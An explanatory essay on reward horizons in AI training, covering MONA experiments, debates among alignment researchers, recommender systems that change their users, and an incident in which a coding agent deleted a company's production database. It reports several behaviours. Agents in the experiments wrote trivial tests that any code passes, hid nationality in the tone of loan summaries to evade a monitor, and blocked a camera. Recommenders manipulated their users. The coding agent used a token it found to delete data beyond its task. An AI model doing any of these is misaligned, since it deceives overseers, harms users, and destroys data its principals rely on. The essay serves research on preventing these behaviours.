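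An agent trained only on immediate reward would drain the reservoir that never refills. If an overseer with γ = 0.9 adds an approval reward of 9 for holding, equal to the expected value of all the later water, the agent holds. This is the controller's earlier one-step calculation, with the approval reward as the terminal value. Farquhar and colleagues prove that with perfect approval, the one-step agent's policy is optimal over the whole future. If the approval instead reflects how well some expert would do from the next state onwards, the agent does at least as well as that expert.

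MONA differs from AlphaZero in where the estimate comes from. AlphaZero learned its terminal values from the results of its own games, so they could favour strategies that no human understood. MONA's come from an overseer's forecast, so training favours a strategy only if the overseer can see the point of it. In *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah call the first kind of far-sightedness "foresight-via-optimization" and the second "foresight-via-reward".

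The reward horizon in training is therefore a single step, although the agent's behaviour can serve a goal years away. Nothing limits the planning horizon, so a capable network might plan many steps ahead to work out which action its overseer will like.

### What the agent has a reason to control

The paper's main theorem, Theorem 3.1, uses a *causal influence diagram*, in which arrows show what affects what. An agent has an instrumental incentive to control something if a chain of arrows runs from its decision, through that thing, to a reward in its objective.

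In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects every later state in the episode, and each state affects a reward that the agent is trained to maximize. The agent therefore has an incentive to control all of those states and rewards. Under MONA, the agent is trained to maximize only the immediate reward and the approval for each action, so it has an incentive to control those two and the next state, but no later state or reward.

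The diagram still has arrows from the action to later states, but those states no longer lead to anything in the agent's objective. The theorem still leaves the agent with an incentive to influence the approval, for example by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. It also concerns what training rewards, which may differ from the goals the trained network ends up with. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a model might pursue a multi-step hack for reasons that this training didn't give it.

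### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three tasks. Both methods received the same rewards, so the comparison isolated the effect of letting later rewards shape earlier actions.

In the first task, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash solved Python problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests for a problem and earned reward if they were valid and correct, whether or not they covered the problem well. It then wrote the code and earned reward for each test the code passed, minus a small penalty for length. The team told the model to act as a bad programmer because it was already too good at these problems for training to improve it much.

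The ordinary agent learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, then wrote a function that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent sorted the list. The ordinary agent earned more reward in training but did worse on separate, high-quality tests that neither agent had seen. The MONA agent also tried easy tests during training, but its test-writing step earned no extra reward for them, so it didn't learn to prefer them.

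In the second task, the model assessed invented loan applications. First it summarised an application, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Then it accepted or rejected the loan after reading only the summary. The team built the data so that the applicant's nationality, Welsh or English, predicted the correct answer every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

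The ordinary agent scored above 0.4 without alerting the monitor. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as having a very low debt-to-income ratio, but described an otherwise identical English teacher as having very little disposable income. Swapping the nationalities alone sharply lowered the ordinary agent's score. The MONA agent scored close to 0.4, and the swap did not change its score.

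In one run the team accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so the model earned reward for mentioning nationality, but it still hid the information in its tone. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training. The experiment is good evidence that reward for the final decision can teach a model to hide its reasoning, but weaker evidence that the monitor's penalty caused the hiding.

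In the third task, Camera Dropbox, an agent pushes boxes into a hole on a small grid. It earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each step. The designers want exactly one box in the hole, so a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then put both in the hole. The reward for the second box offsets the penalty for 100 steps, and an episode lasts only 50, so the hack increases the total reward whenever there is time for it.

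The team based the approval reward on how well a policy that behaved as intended would do from each state. With accurate approval and a one-step horizon, the agent pushed in a single box. As the team lengthened the optimisation horizon, the agent began to block the camera. Adding random errors to the approval made the agent fail more often at short horizons, though some intermediate horizons still gave good performance without hacking. In a version where blocking the camera took three boxes, a longer horizon was safe because the hack took longer. Developers of real systems won't know how long the shortest hack takes, so they can't use this result to determine a safe horizon.

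One agent also started from a policy that always blocked the camera, and training with MONA removed the habit. This shows that the method can undo a hack as well as steer an agent away from discovering one. But the approval in this task came from a policy that could already do the task the right way, and an overseer of a harder task may not know what the right way is.

### When approval depends on outcomes

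The hack can return if the overseer checks their forecast by simulating what happens next. Farquhar and colleagues tried this with the loans. A *frozen* model, one that was no longer learning, read each summary and made the decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval reward for the summary. The agent still optimised only one step, but it learned to write about English applicants in a tone that led the frozen model to reject them.

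Simulation restored the causal path from the agent's summary to its reward, because the summary affected the simulated decision and that decision set the approval reward. The agent could no longer gain by coordinating with its own second step, but it could gain by steering the frozen model. Ordinary training in the original task had gone through a similar stage. The agent first exploited habits that the frozen model shared, then developed signals that its own second step could read better than the frozen model could.

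The paper orders ways of giving approval by how much they depend on outcomes. At the safe end, the overseer asks whether an action would help if they had to finish the task themselves. This rules out plans the overseer could recognise as good but not carry out. In a middle option, the overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without seeing what the agent does next. According to the paper, this will probably be the right option most often. At the other end, the overseer lets the whole episode play out and rewards each action for the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

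A more capable forecaster isn't always safer. Traders in a prediction market might notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary and correctly forecast that the decision will earn a high reward, without mentioning that the designers would object. The overseer would then unknowingly reward the hack.

Real overseers will often be trained models that imitate human judgement. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) made a first attempt to test such overseers. In the original team's released data for a neural-network agent, ordinary training ended with hacking in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%, while MONA with perfect approval ended with hacking in 0% and the intended behaviour in 99.9%. Heath replaced the perfect approval with two classifiers, which estimated the chance that behaviour was as intended and the chance that it was a hack. The best agent trained this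 way never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

That result is weak evidence about safety, because the agent mostly failed at the task. It had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath attributes the low score to too little training. The agent had little chance to learn to cheat with two boxes when it hadn't yet reliably learned to push one into a hole.

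### No guarantee, and no limit on what one step does

MONA does not prevent single-step hacks. In the coding task, an agent could write a function that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Agents sometimes did this, although in the final version the penalty for long code outweighed the benefit.

Nor can Farquhar and colleagues prove that a shorter horizon always makes long hacks less likely. Their counterexample has three steps and a single choice at the start, between an upper and a lower path. A one-step agent takes the upper path, for a total reward of 91, while a two-step agent takes the lower path, for −91. Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on the upper path and −1, 10 and −100 on the lower one would produce these totals:

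| Steps the agent counts | Upper path | Lower path | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | Upper |
| 2 | −9 | 9 | Lower |
| 3 | 91 | −91 | Upper |

The one-step agent chooses the best path only because that path happens to have the highest first reward. The two-step agent plans further ahead but chooses a worse path. If the 100 at the end of the upper path were the reward for a hack, the one-step agent would carry out the hack and the two-step agent would avoid it. The paper argues that such accidents are much less dangerous than deliberate optimisation, because long hacks that look good but are bad are hard to find by chance. That seems right for most tasks, but it is an empirical judgement rather than a proven result.

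In the blog post, Farquhar and colleagues add two ways a hack could still happen. Each step towards it might look best to the overseer. Or the agent might use a single action to commit its future selves to a goal of its own. Training gives the agent no incentive to do this, but might still select the kind of agent that thinks it is a good idea.

Each step therefore has to be small enough for the overseer to evaluate and too small to do unacceptable damage. A natural step might be one turn of dialogue or one request to a website. Farquhar and colleagues rely on designers to choose steps with limited impact, but they concede that the right size for very capable agents may be both very small and unknown.

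A short step can also have a very long consequence horizon. Suppose the reservoir's overseer wrongly believes that it refills after one empty step. If that were true, draining it would be the better policy, as it was for the patient controller earlier, so the overseer approves. The agent drains the reservoir in one step, and it stays empty forever. This involved no multi-step hack, and the agent did what its overseer wanted. If the overseer discovers the mistake a minute later, they can stop approving of draining but can't refill the reservoir, so they have to judge irreversible actions correctly the first time.

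The method also reduces performance. In 2016, the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues advised developers to improve monitoring first rather than use MONA on the systems of early 2025, but they expect monitoring to stop being enough later. In their example, an agent trained to make money starts sending ransomware, and a scanner catches the malicious code. Ordinary training against that scanner could teach the agent to compress the code to get it past the scanner. MONA training wouldn't encourage this, because compressing the code doesn't look any more useful to the overseer.

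### Ngo's objections

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued against this kind of training in 2020, before the experiments. His practical objection was that it puts too much of the work on the overseer. People only had to recognise a win to train AlphaGo in the ordinary way, but they would have had to know the value of each move to train it by approval. In ordinary training, people can also judge a speech after hearing the audience's reaction, or a business idea after someone has tried it.

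Ngo also doubted that anyone gets much safety in return. For any approval function M, there is a reward function that makes the same behaviour optimal for an agent with a long horizon:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ × the maximum, over actions a′, of M(s′, a′)

In the reservoir example, holding has a total score of 10, draining has a total score of 3, and an empty reservoir is worth 0. With γ = 0.9, the formula recovers the original rewards, which are 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1 for holding and 3 − 0 = 3 for draining. A far-sighted agent given those rewards and a one-step agent given the total scores as approval both hold. Both may need to reason about the distant future to make that choice, so Ngo saw no reason to expect short-sighted training to produce a short-sighted mind.

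Ngo's third objection was about manipulation. Imagine an AI system that writes a novel one paragraph at a time, with propaganda spread over the later chapters. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book. If the prediction is detailed enough, the overseer reads the propaganda, is swayed, and gives the first paragraph a higher score. Ngo doubted that a prediction with too little detail to sway the overseer would have enough for supervising difficult work, such as choosing the right bolts for a rocket months before anyone assembles it.

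Rohin Shah, later the senior author of the MONA paper, replied that he agreed about the short-sighted mind but not about the safety benefit. In his view, a small error in a reward function can make a catastrophe optimal, because nearly any simple goal gives a long-horizon agent reasons to gain power, whereas a small error in approval is unlikely to do so, because a person would have to approve the steps towards the catastrophe. He gave the example of a boat-racing program that circled to collect points instead of finishing the race, which nobody watching would have approved. He also argued that someone has to predict the effects of long-term actions anyway, so approval doesn't add that work, since nobody can wait a century to reward an action.

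Ngo answered that an overseer who approves any action expected to produce more berries will also approve of gaining power, if power leads to more berries. An overseer could object to unauthorised power, but designers who were equally able to notice the problem could also write a reward function that penalises it. Alex Turner thought this argument was hasty, because many separate judgements would all have to favour the dangerous plan. Evan Hubinger pointed to a kind of training that avoids the issue by rewarding the agent for matching what the overseer would have done, so that nobody has to forecast the effects of the agent's action.

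By the end, Shah and Ngo agreed on what divided them. Shah thought overseers could often judge an action without working out its consequences, as people do when they follow habits and moral rules. He also expected the overseer to be more capable than the agent, perhaps with help from AI systems that argue for and against each action. Ngo thought that to judge new and difficult strategies, the overseer would have to predict their outcomes.

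The equivalence in Ngo's formula holds only if someone first converts the approval into a matching reward function. In the MONA coding and loan tasks, where both methods used the same imperfect rewards, they taught very different behaviour. But the frozen-model experiment supports Ngo's point about manipulation, because the hack returned when the simulation of what comes next was detailed enough. It is still unclear whether an overseer can do without such detail in a really hard task, because none of the three tasks was hard enough to test this and Heath's training runs were too short.

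### Long plans from a system rewarded at once

If overseers can recognise good plans, a system with a short reward horizon could still do long-term work. Carlsmith gives an example in *Scheming AIs*. Suppose someone wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. They ask an AI system that cares only about the reward it gets for the plan or next step it has just proposed. If they can tell good proposals from bad ones, the system's best way to earn its reward is to propose steps that lead to the money.

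The argument relies on the difference between producing a plan and checking one. The plan covers two years and may be too hard for any human to produce, but the system produced it for a reward that arrives today. It has no stake in the money, so it has no long-term reason to gain power. Carlsmith suggests thinking of it as a series of separate agents, each concerned only with its own moment. He assumes the system isn't powerful enough to seize control of the reward process, because even a system with a short horizon would have a reason to do that.

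He lists four reasons why someone might accept all this and still not be reassured:

- The tasks that matter most may be too hard for people to check.
- Developers may not be able to give a system only short-term goals, even if they try.
- Someone could fairly easily turn such a system into a dangerous long-term optimiser. Carlsmith thinks this worry is correct.
- Training systems directly on long-term goals may simply work better, and competitors may do that.

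On the first point, he notes that failed checks need not lead to a takeover. If the system can convince people to reward plans that won't work, they get plans that only look good. Such plans are better than a plan to seize power, but they can still ruin the people who follow them.

### After the reward is paid

Suppose the system earns its reward in January for a plan to start an investment firm, and the firm collapses in December. With a one-step reward horizon, the collapse doesn't affect the system's reward, so people bear all the risk of later failure. The founder who approved the plan loses the business, and the customers, who never saw the plan, lose their savings.

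An employer can deal with this by holding back an executive's bonus until the results are in. But if developers held back an agent's reward until December, the agent would have a reason to control everything that affects the December result, including the accounts. MONA removes the chain of arrows that would make the agent accountable for the outcome. Developers can't fully avoid this by training the overseer to reproduce the eventual results, because Farquhar and colleagues also rule out approval derived from outcomes.

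Concern for the future therefore has to come from whoever gives the reward. Carlsmith points out that developers already work this way when they train chatbots to be harmless. Straight after the conversation, they reward the chatbot for refusing to help build a bomb, even if the bomb wouldn't go off for ten years. This works because anyone can see what is wrong with the request, but it is harder to see which of two investment plans will fail in its eleventh month.

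A forecast would help, but a short-sighted system may not try to give a good one. *Recursive forecasting*, an April 2026 post by Arun based mostly on Mallen's ideas, describes a hypothetical model whose forecasts for the next month are excellent because training checked them against events. Its three-month forecasts are polished but wrong. Nobody could wait three months to reward them, so a grader scored them on how convincing they looked.

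The post proposes a chain of short forecasts. For a November election, the model predicts in August what its September forecast will be, in September what its October forecast will be, and in October the election result. Each forecast is rewarded a month later according to how well it matches the next one, or the election result in the case of the October forecast. If the model expects its later forecasts to be accurate, its best strategy in August is to forecast the election accurately too. No reward takes more than a month, but the real outcome influences the whole chain.

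This proposal includes no experiments and has several weak points. The model has to believe that developers will give the rewards, and the developers have to control the reward process until the end. A forecast can also change what it predicts, as when several companies abandon caution because a model forecast that their rivals would. Shared biases can add up. If every forecast is two percentage points too optimistic about the next, the August forecast is six points too high, although training on the errors should reduce this. One reader asked why developers don't simply train a model to forecast events that happened between the end of its pretraining data and the present, since they already know those answers.

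An overseer might want to use such forecasts to decide which actions to approve, but Arun warns against training another AI system to score well on them. Because the forecasts depend on how people will eventually measure the outcome, that system could learn to tamper with the measurements.

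## Recommender systems that change their users

A recommender system chooses which articles, videos or posts to show each user. If its designers train it to get the next click, its reward horizon is a single click. Unlike the overseer in approval-based training, a user who clicks does not predict what will follow. What the system shows can also change what that user clicks on later.

Suppose a news app has one reader and two kinds of article. The reader clicks on 32% of angry opinion pieces and 30% of long reports. Every article the app shows raises the reader's click rate for that kind by one percentage point, up to 50% for opinion pieces and 80% for reports. The app picks whichever kind currently has the higher click rate, so it starts with an opinion piece and never shows a report. After 18 articles, the reader clicks on 50% of opinion pieces and still 30% of reports.

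The app's search didn't cover this change, and its objective gave the change no weight. The app would have picked the same articles for a reader whose tastes never changed. But the change affects what the app learns next, because its new training data come from a reader who now strongly prefers opinion pieces.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named this effect in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. A distributional shift is a change in the statistical make-up of the data an algorithm receives, and it is *auto-induced* if the algorithm's own behaviour causes it. A recommender can change what its users want, as the news app does, or change who its users are. Suppose a system predicts clicks with 90% accuracy for half its users and 50% for the rest, averaging 70%. If the less predictable half gets annoyed and leaves, average accuracy rises to 90%, even though the system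 has not become better at predicting anyone's clicks.

Krueger and colleagues would call that cheating in a news recommender, but they don't consider such shifts bad in themselves. A system that warns drivers of collisions is meant to prevent the collisions it predicts.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

A short reward horizon ought to keep a system from changing its users on purpose, since the benefit would come too late to count. In 2020, Krueger and colleagues built very simple tests of whether it does. The main one adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Here a learner plays each round against its own previous move, for these rewards:

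| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next one by 1, so it is worthwhile only if the discount factor γ is above 1/2. The learners in the test had γ = 0, so they should always defect, which gives −1/2 per step, even though always cooperating would give 0. The test is a prisoner's dilemma, but a learner passes by defecting. Cooperation here represents giving up reward now to change the world in a way that brings more reward later, such as by making users easier to predict.

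Ordinary learners almost always passed. The team then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side and, at regular intervals, overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. It tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 and left the reward and the discount factor unchanged. With large populations and short intervals between rounds of selection, the learners often failed by cooperating.

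The selection step measured only each learner's reward on the last step of the interval, so it was nominally as short-sighted as the learners. But selection still depended on the results of earlier moves, because a learner that has cooperated for a while scores 0 on that last step, and one that has defected for a while scores −1/2.

Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five cooperating learners and selection after every step. One learner switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so selection replaces another learner with a copy of it. At the next step the copy also earns 1/2, because the learner it replaced had just cooperated, but the original defector gets −1/2. If we extend their example by one step, both defectors earn −1/2 while the cooperators still earn 0, so selection starts to turn the defectors back into cooperators and defecting dies out.

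The team suspected two causes and tested each separately. The first was that selection works over a longer period than the learners do. When the team replaced selection with an outer layer of training that maximised total reward over the last T steps, cooperation appeared only if T was greater than 1. The second was the correlation between neighbouring moves, which also misled the Q-learning agents described earlier, even though they involved no selection. Of those 30 agents, 10 settled on cooperating most of the time, and such failures still occurred in longer runs of 50,000 steps.

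However, the Q-learning result appeared only after the team fixed the starting state as "cooperated" and gave each learner an artificial memory of having defected and lost 1/2. Without this setup, the learners always learned to defect. So the experiment shows that a learner with γ = 0 *can* act as if it cared about the future, but gives little evidence of how often one would.

A company does something similar by hand when it runs several versions of its feed for a month, each on a separate group of users, and keeps the version with the most clicks. Even if each version was trained only to get the next click, the winner could be the one whose users changed over the month in ways that most increased their clicking.

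### Rotating the learners

The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that cooperates then benefits whichever learner comes next, so it gains no advantage in selection. Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training, although with 10 learners and selection at every step, learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also made every Q-learning run pass.

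It did not work in the team's simulated news service, which had ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing a user an article always increased their interest in its topic, and the more the top article interested them, the more loyal they became to the service. Twenty learners predicted clicks, and half the runs used selection, which copied the most accurate learners every ten steps.

Selection made the predictions accurate sooner than ordinary training did. It also changed users' interests faster and further, and changed the mix of users faster. At accuracies below 60%, it caused less change than ordinary training at the same accuracy. It caused more change only above 60%, which suggests that a learner has to predict fairly well before it can exploit how easily its users can be changed.

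Context swapping barely affected this drift. Krueger and colleagues think swapping doesn't suit the task, because the copies of the service diverge and a learner that has adapted to one audience then has to serve another. Swapping mainly made learning worse when there was no selection.

Users also changed in the runs without selection, because the team had built the simulation so that any recommendation changes them. The audience typically collapsed to a single type within a few hundred steps. Selection added to a shift that would have happened anyway. The team called the environment "an extremely crude representation of reality", so the speed of this collapse is not evidence about real services.

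### From tiny learners to language models

The learner in the prisoner's dilemma had one adjustable number. *Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs*, a later forum post by a member of the team, proposes how to give the same test to a large language model but reports no results.

The test is hard to apply to a language model mainly because it was designed for learning algorithms, and a language model is already trained. Researchers could explain the game in a prompt, but then a failure might only reflect the wording. Or they could fine-tune the model on the game with γ = 0 and see whether it learns to cooperate. The post would treat cooperation in that case as fairly strong evidence that the model is malign, and recommends investigating it before deployment.

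That seems too strong, given what the post itself says about imitation. A language model has read a lot about people who make sacrifices for their future, so it might cooperate because it is copying them. A commenter calls this a central obstacle. One suggested workaround is to set the test in an invented language, far from anything in the training data. A model might also recognise the game, since the 2020 paper is probably in its training data.

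*Steering behaviour*, a separate forum experiment on far-sightedness in language models, prompted a similar dispute. If the prompt describes an AI that never says anything offensive, a model will steer the conversation away from offensive topics whether or not it is short-sighted. The experimenter accepted this and argued that steering is evidence of far-sightedness only when the prompt contains no such description.

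### Three effects of a longer horizon

Researchers had given conflicting advice on whether a short horizon protects users. Krueger and colleagues recommended a short horizon, others had found harmful influence even at a horizon of one step, and YouTube had lengthened its horizon to get rid of clickbait. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) tried to reconcile these views in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

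In their model, the scores a person gives to a system's actions depend on the person's *cognitive state*, which includes preferences, beliefs and moods, and the system's actions can change that state. A recommender that maximises clicks over time adds up these scores, each based on the person's cognitive state at that moment. The system influences the person if their cognitive state develops differently from how it would have if the system had done nothing. Influence, like the consequence horizon, therefore depends on a baseline.

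A longer horizon lets the system discover more kinds of influence, because an agent trained over fewer than N steps cannot carry out a manipulation that takes N steps.

A longer horizon also gives a system more time to benefit from influencing its users. In one example, a system can expose a user, Bob, to conspiracy theories. Bob hates the first exposure and scores it at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later exposure at +100. The total score is zero after two exposures and +100 after three. A system that counts three or more steps therefore exposes Bob to the theories, but one that counts only the first step does not.

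The remaining effect works in the opposite direction, since a longer horizon can include the harmful effects of influence. Clickbait gets a click now but leaves the user disillusioned with later recommendations. A system that counts only the next click will show clickbait to any user who hasn't yet lost trust, while one that looks further ahead won't. If the horizon moves forward so that the system always looks a few steps ahead, it keeps showing proper news, but a system that counts reward only up to a fixed end switches to clickbait on the last step, because no later clicks count.

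Carroll and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a long enough horizon makes influencing the user optimal. They assume a finite, deterministic environment, a person with two possible reward functions, and an action that irreversibly switches the person from one to the other. If the best long-run average reward after the switch is higher, by some fixed margin, than any the system could get without it, then every optimal policy makes the switch once the horizon is long enough. The system loses reward once by switching but gains the margin at every later step, so if it loses 200 units of reward and gains 2 per step, it comes out ahead after 100 steps.

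The arithmetic is much the same for the news app, although both of its options change the reader. Showing only reports loses clicks at first, but the click rate can eventually reach 80% instead of 50%. An app that counts clicks over 30 or more articles gets more of them by turning its reader towards reports. The theorem applies whether or not the change is harmful, so it also covers teachers and therapists who accept some early resistance for the sake of a later change.

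### Influence that pays only at middling horizons

One of the paper's examples combines all three effects. A system must decide at the start whether to influence a user, and then stick to its choice. Leaving the user alone gives a reward of 1 per step. Influencing the user gives a reward of −10 on each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero. The influence might be a push towards a craze that the user resists at first, takes up eagerly and then tires of.

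| Steps counted | Total with influence | Total without | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | 1 | Leave alone |
| 2 | −20 | 2 | Leave alone |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | Leave alone |
| 6 | 10 | 6 | Influence |
| 11 | 25 | 11 | Influence |
| 15 | 19 | 15 | Influence |
| 16 | 15 | 16 | Leave alone |

With a horizon of one step, the system can't change the user, because the change takes two steps. With two to five steps, it can change the user, but the reward it gains is less than the reward it gives up. With six to 15 steps, influencing the user increases total reward. Beyond that, the user's fading interest cancels the gains. The theorem doesn't apply here, since influence has no lasting advantage. A designer who found this behaviour at a horizon of ten could remove it by cutting the horizon to five or by raising it to 16.

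Real platforms can influence their users in many ways at once, and each kind of influence is worthwhile over a different range of horizons. Carroll and colleagues imagine a service that lengthens its horizon to get rid of clickbait. The longer horizon then makes it worthwhile to foster addiction, which takes longer to establish. Shortening the horizon again to stop the addiction could bring the clickbait back. The researchers don't claim to know whether today's recommenders discover such long-term strategies.

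### Session time as a hidden long horizon

The length of a recommender's horizon can also be hard to determine. Carroll and colleagues give the example of YouTube in 2016, which chose each video based on the watch time it predicted for the whole session. The system picked one video at a time, without planning. But session length also depends on later recommendations, so the prediction worked like a terminal value added to a one-step search.

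Repeated retraining strengthens this effect. The first model learns how long people keep watching after each video, given the current recommendations. The next version of the recommender favours videos that lead to long sessions, which changes the recommendations that follow, and the second model learns from those. Carroll and colleagues argue that in a simple version of this cycle, the system would eventually reach the best policy for the whole session, as if someone had trained it to plan that far ahead. An auditor who saw it rank one video at a time could easily call it myopic, because its planning horizon is short, even though its reward horizon is the whole session.

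### Incentives and by-products

The news app that counts 30 articles has an instrumental incentive to change its reader, because the change produces later clicks, while the app that counts one click changes its reader only as a by-product. Cutting the horizon from 30 articles to one removes the incentive, but the reader ends up liking angry opinion pieces instead of long reports. This result may be better or worse, depending on the articles.

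Krueger and colleagues note in a footnote that removing a system's incentive to change people's preferences doesn't prohibit it from changing them or give it an incentive to *preserve* them. They often prefer this, because people should be able to change their minds when they meet good arguments.

Carroll and colleagues use the word "incentive" more broadly. They say an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy changes the person, whatever the reason. Suppose designers reward a system only for acting as randomly as possible. It gains nothing by changing anyone, but if random behaviour happens to change people, the broad definition counts this as an incentive. They chose this definition because they doubt the common assumption that accidental influence is milder than deliberate influence. Under it, a recommender that promotes clickbait because its horizon is one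 click has an incentive to influence users. In the narrower sense it doesn't, because it is rewarded for the click and gains nothing from the user's disillusionment.

Even the narrower kind of incentive can remain at a horizon of one step, because a short horizon helps only if the benefit of changing someone arrives after the cut-off. Developers often train chatbots on ratings that people give after reading a reply, when it may already have influenced them. Flattery, a confident tone or a convenient omission can raise the score. In Bob's case, a system that he rated after his conversion would convert him even if it counted only one step.

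Designers who want to limit by-products have to restrict the effects themselves. Carroll and colleagues consider requiring a person's cognitive state to develop exactly as it would have without the system. This rules out every kind of influence, but in most of their examples the only policy that satisfies it is to do nothing. A looser rule allows influence if every version of the person, before and after, would rate the result at least as highly as having no system. Bob's earlier and later selves disagree completely, so this rule also allows the system only to do nothing in his case.

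### Seven weeks on X

Evidence from real users has grown since these models were published. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report a 2023 field experiment that randomly assigned active US users of X to an algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks. According to Nature Asia, 4,965 people took part and were surveyed before and after. Users who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more engaged, and their political opinions became more conservative.

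Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that users began following conservative activists' accounts while it was on and kept following them afterward. Switching it on shifted users' views on current political questions, but the researchers detected no effect on which party users identified with.

Bocconi University's *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics Right* describes an earlier study, conducted with Meta during the 2020 US election, which found that switching off Facebook's algorithm had no measurable effect on political attitudes. The algorithm may still have influenced users, because switching it off reveals only the effects that fade once it is gone. If it had changed people years earlier and the change had lasted, the study would have found the same thing. An experiment that starts with users who don't yet have the algorithm has a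 better baseline for detecting such changes.

A recommendation algorithm's brief action can have a long consequence horizon if it changes which accounts a user follows. When the algorithm shows a post and the user follows its author, a chronological feed will then deliver that author's posts without the algorithm's help. Even a feed that X had optimised purely for the next click could have this effect.

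The experiment doesn't show whether the political shift was a by-product or something the algorithm benefited from. Engagement rose along with the shift, which is consistent with both explanations. Seven weeks is also too short to show how long the shift lasts. It could persist for years if people rarely revise whom they follow, or wear off as they lose interest in the accounts.

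## A production database deleted in nine seconds

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The agent was Cursor, a programming assistant, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The deletion took one command and, by the founder's account, nine seconds. Its effects lasted for days, and some looked permanent for most of a weekend.

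### The deletion

Most of the details come from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day. He writes that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a *volume*, a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data. It used an access token, a kind of password for programs, that it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could delete anything. The agent sent the command through Railway's API, the interface that programs use, which didn't require confirmation. The volume held the production database, the one customers rely on, along with its backups.

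In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's side and confirms that an agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume, and that the API carried out the command at once, with no way to undo it. Only Crane reports the mismatched credential, the nine seconds and the safety rules in the agent's instructions. Abdelwahab also writes that the agent was trying to fix something unrelated, but Railway probably learned that from Crane. Crane says that every Railway token had full powers, while Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed but that the process for creating tokens made the broadest too easy to choose.

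The deletion happened on Friday 24 April, but some reports give the wrong date. Cape Argus (2026) dates Crane's post to Saturday 25 April, and Crane wrote in it that the deletion happened "yesterday afternoon". Crane also calls 23 April the day before the incident. A news report in the AI Incident Database, *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), dates the deletion to "Friday, April 25", although that Friday was the 24th and the same report puts 23 April one day before the deletion. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, implies the 25th by describing the following Monday as two days later.

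When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database, it produced what he calls a confession. It listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. The confession isn't evidence of the agent's motives, because the model wrote it afterwards, and a language model can write a plausible explanation of a mistake whether or not it matches the cause. The Verge, in *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*, also advised readers to be skeptical of what the chatbot reported about itself. The agent may have failed to foresee the loss, foreseen it and given it little weight, or not considered consequences at all, so the incident doesn't reveal its reward horizon.

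### Seconds, days and months

Reports of the incident mix up several durations:

| What | Duration |
|---|---|
| The command | 9 seconds, according to Crane |
| The agent's task | Not reported |
| The full outage | Less than the 30-odd hours between the deletion and Crane's post |
| The period whose records were missing | 3 months |
| The time they stayed missing | About 3 days |

Farrant reports an outage of more than 30 hours. But Crane wrote in a post roughly 30 hours after the deletion that PocketOS had already restored an old backup and its customers were working again, with large gaps in their data.

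Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* distinguishes *recovery time*, how long a restore takes, from *recovery point*, how old the restored copy is. PocketOS's first restore was fairly quick but used a three-month-old copy, so three months of data were missing. On Saturday morning, firms had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, and expected that clearing up mismatches with the payment records would take weeks.

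On Monday 27 April, Crane announced in a post that Railway had recovered the data. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reproduces the post. Abdelwahab says the customer has all of its data again.

### Why the loss ended

The loss was temporary because Railway could still recover a copy of the data. The agent's command would have been the same if the loss had been permanent. Abdelwahab mentions "disaster backups" that Railway keeps at another site for every customer, but doesn't say whether the restored data came from them. He says the deletion made PocketOS's ordinary backups look unavailable.

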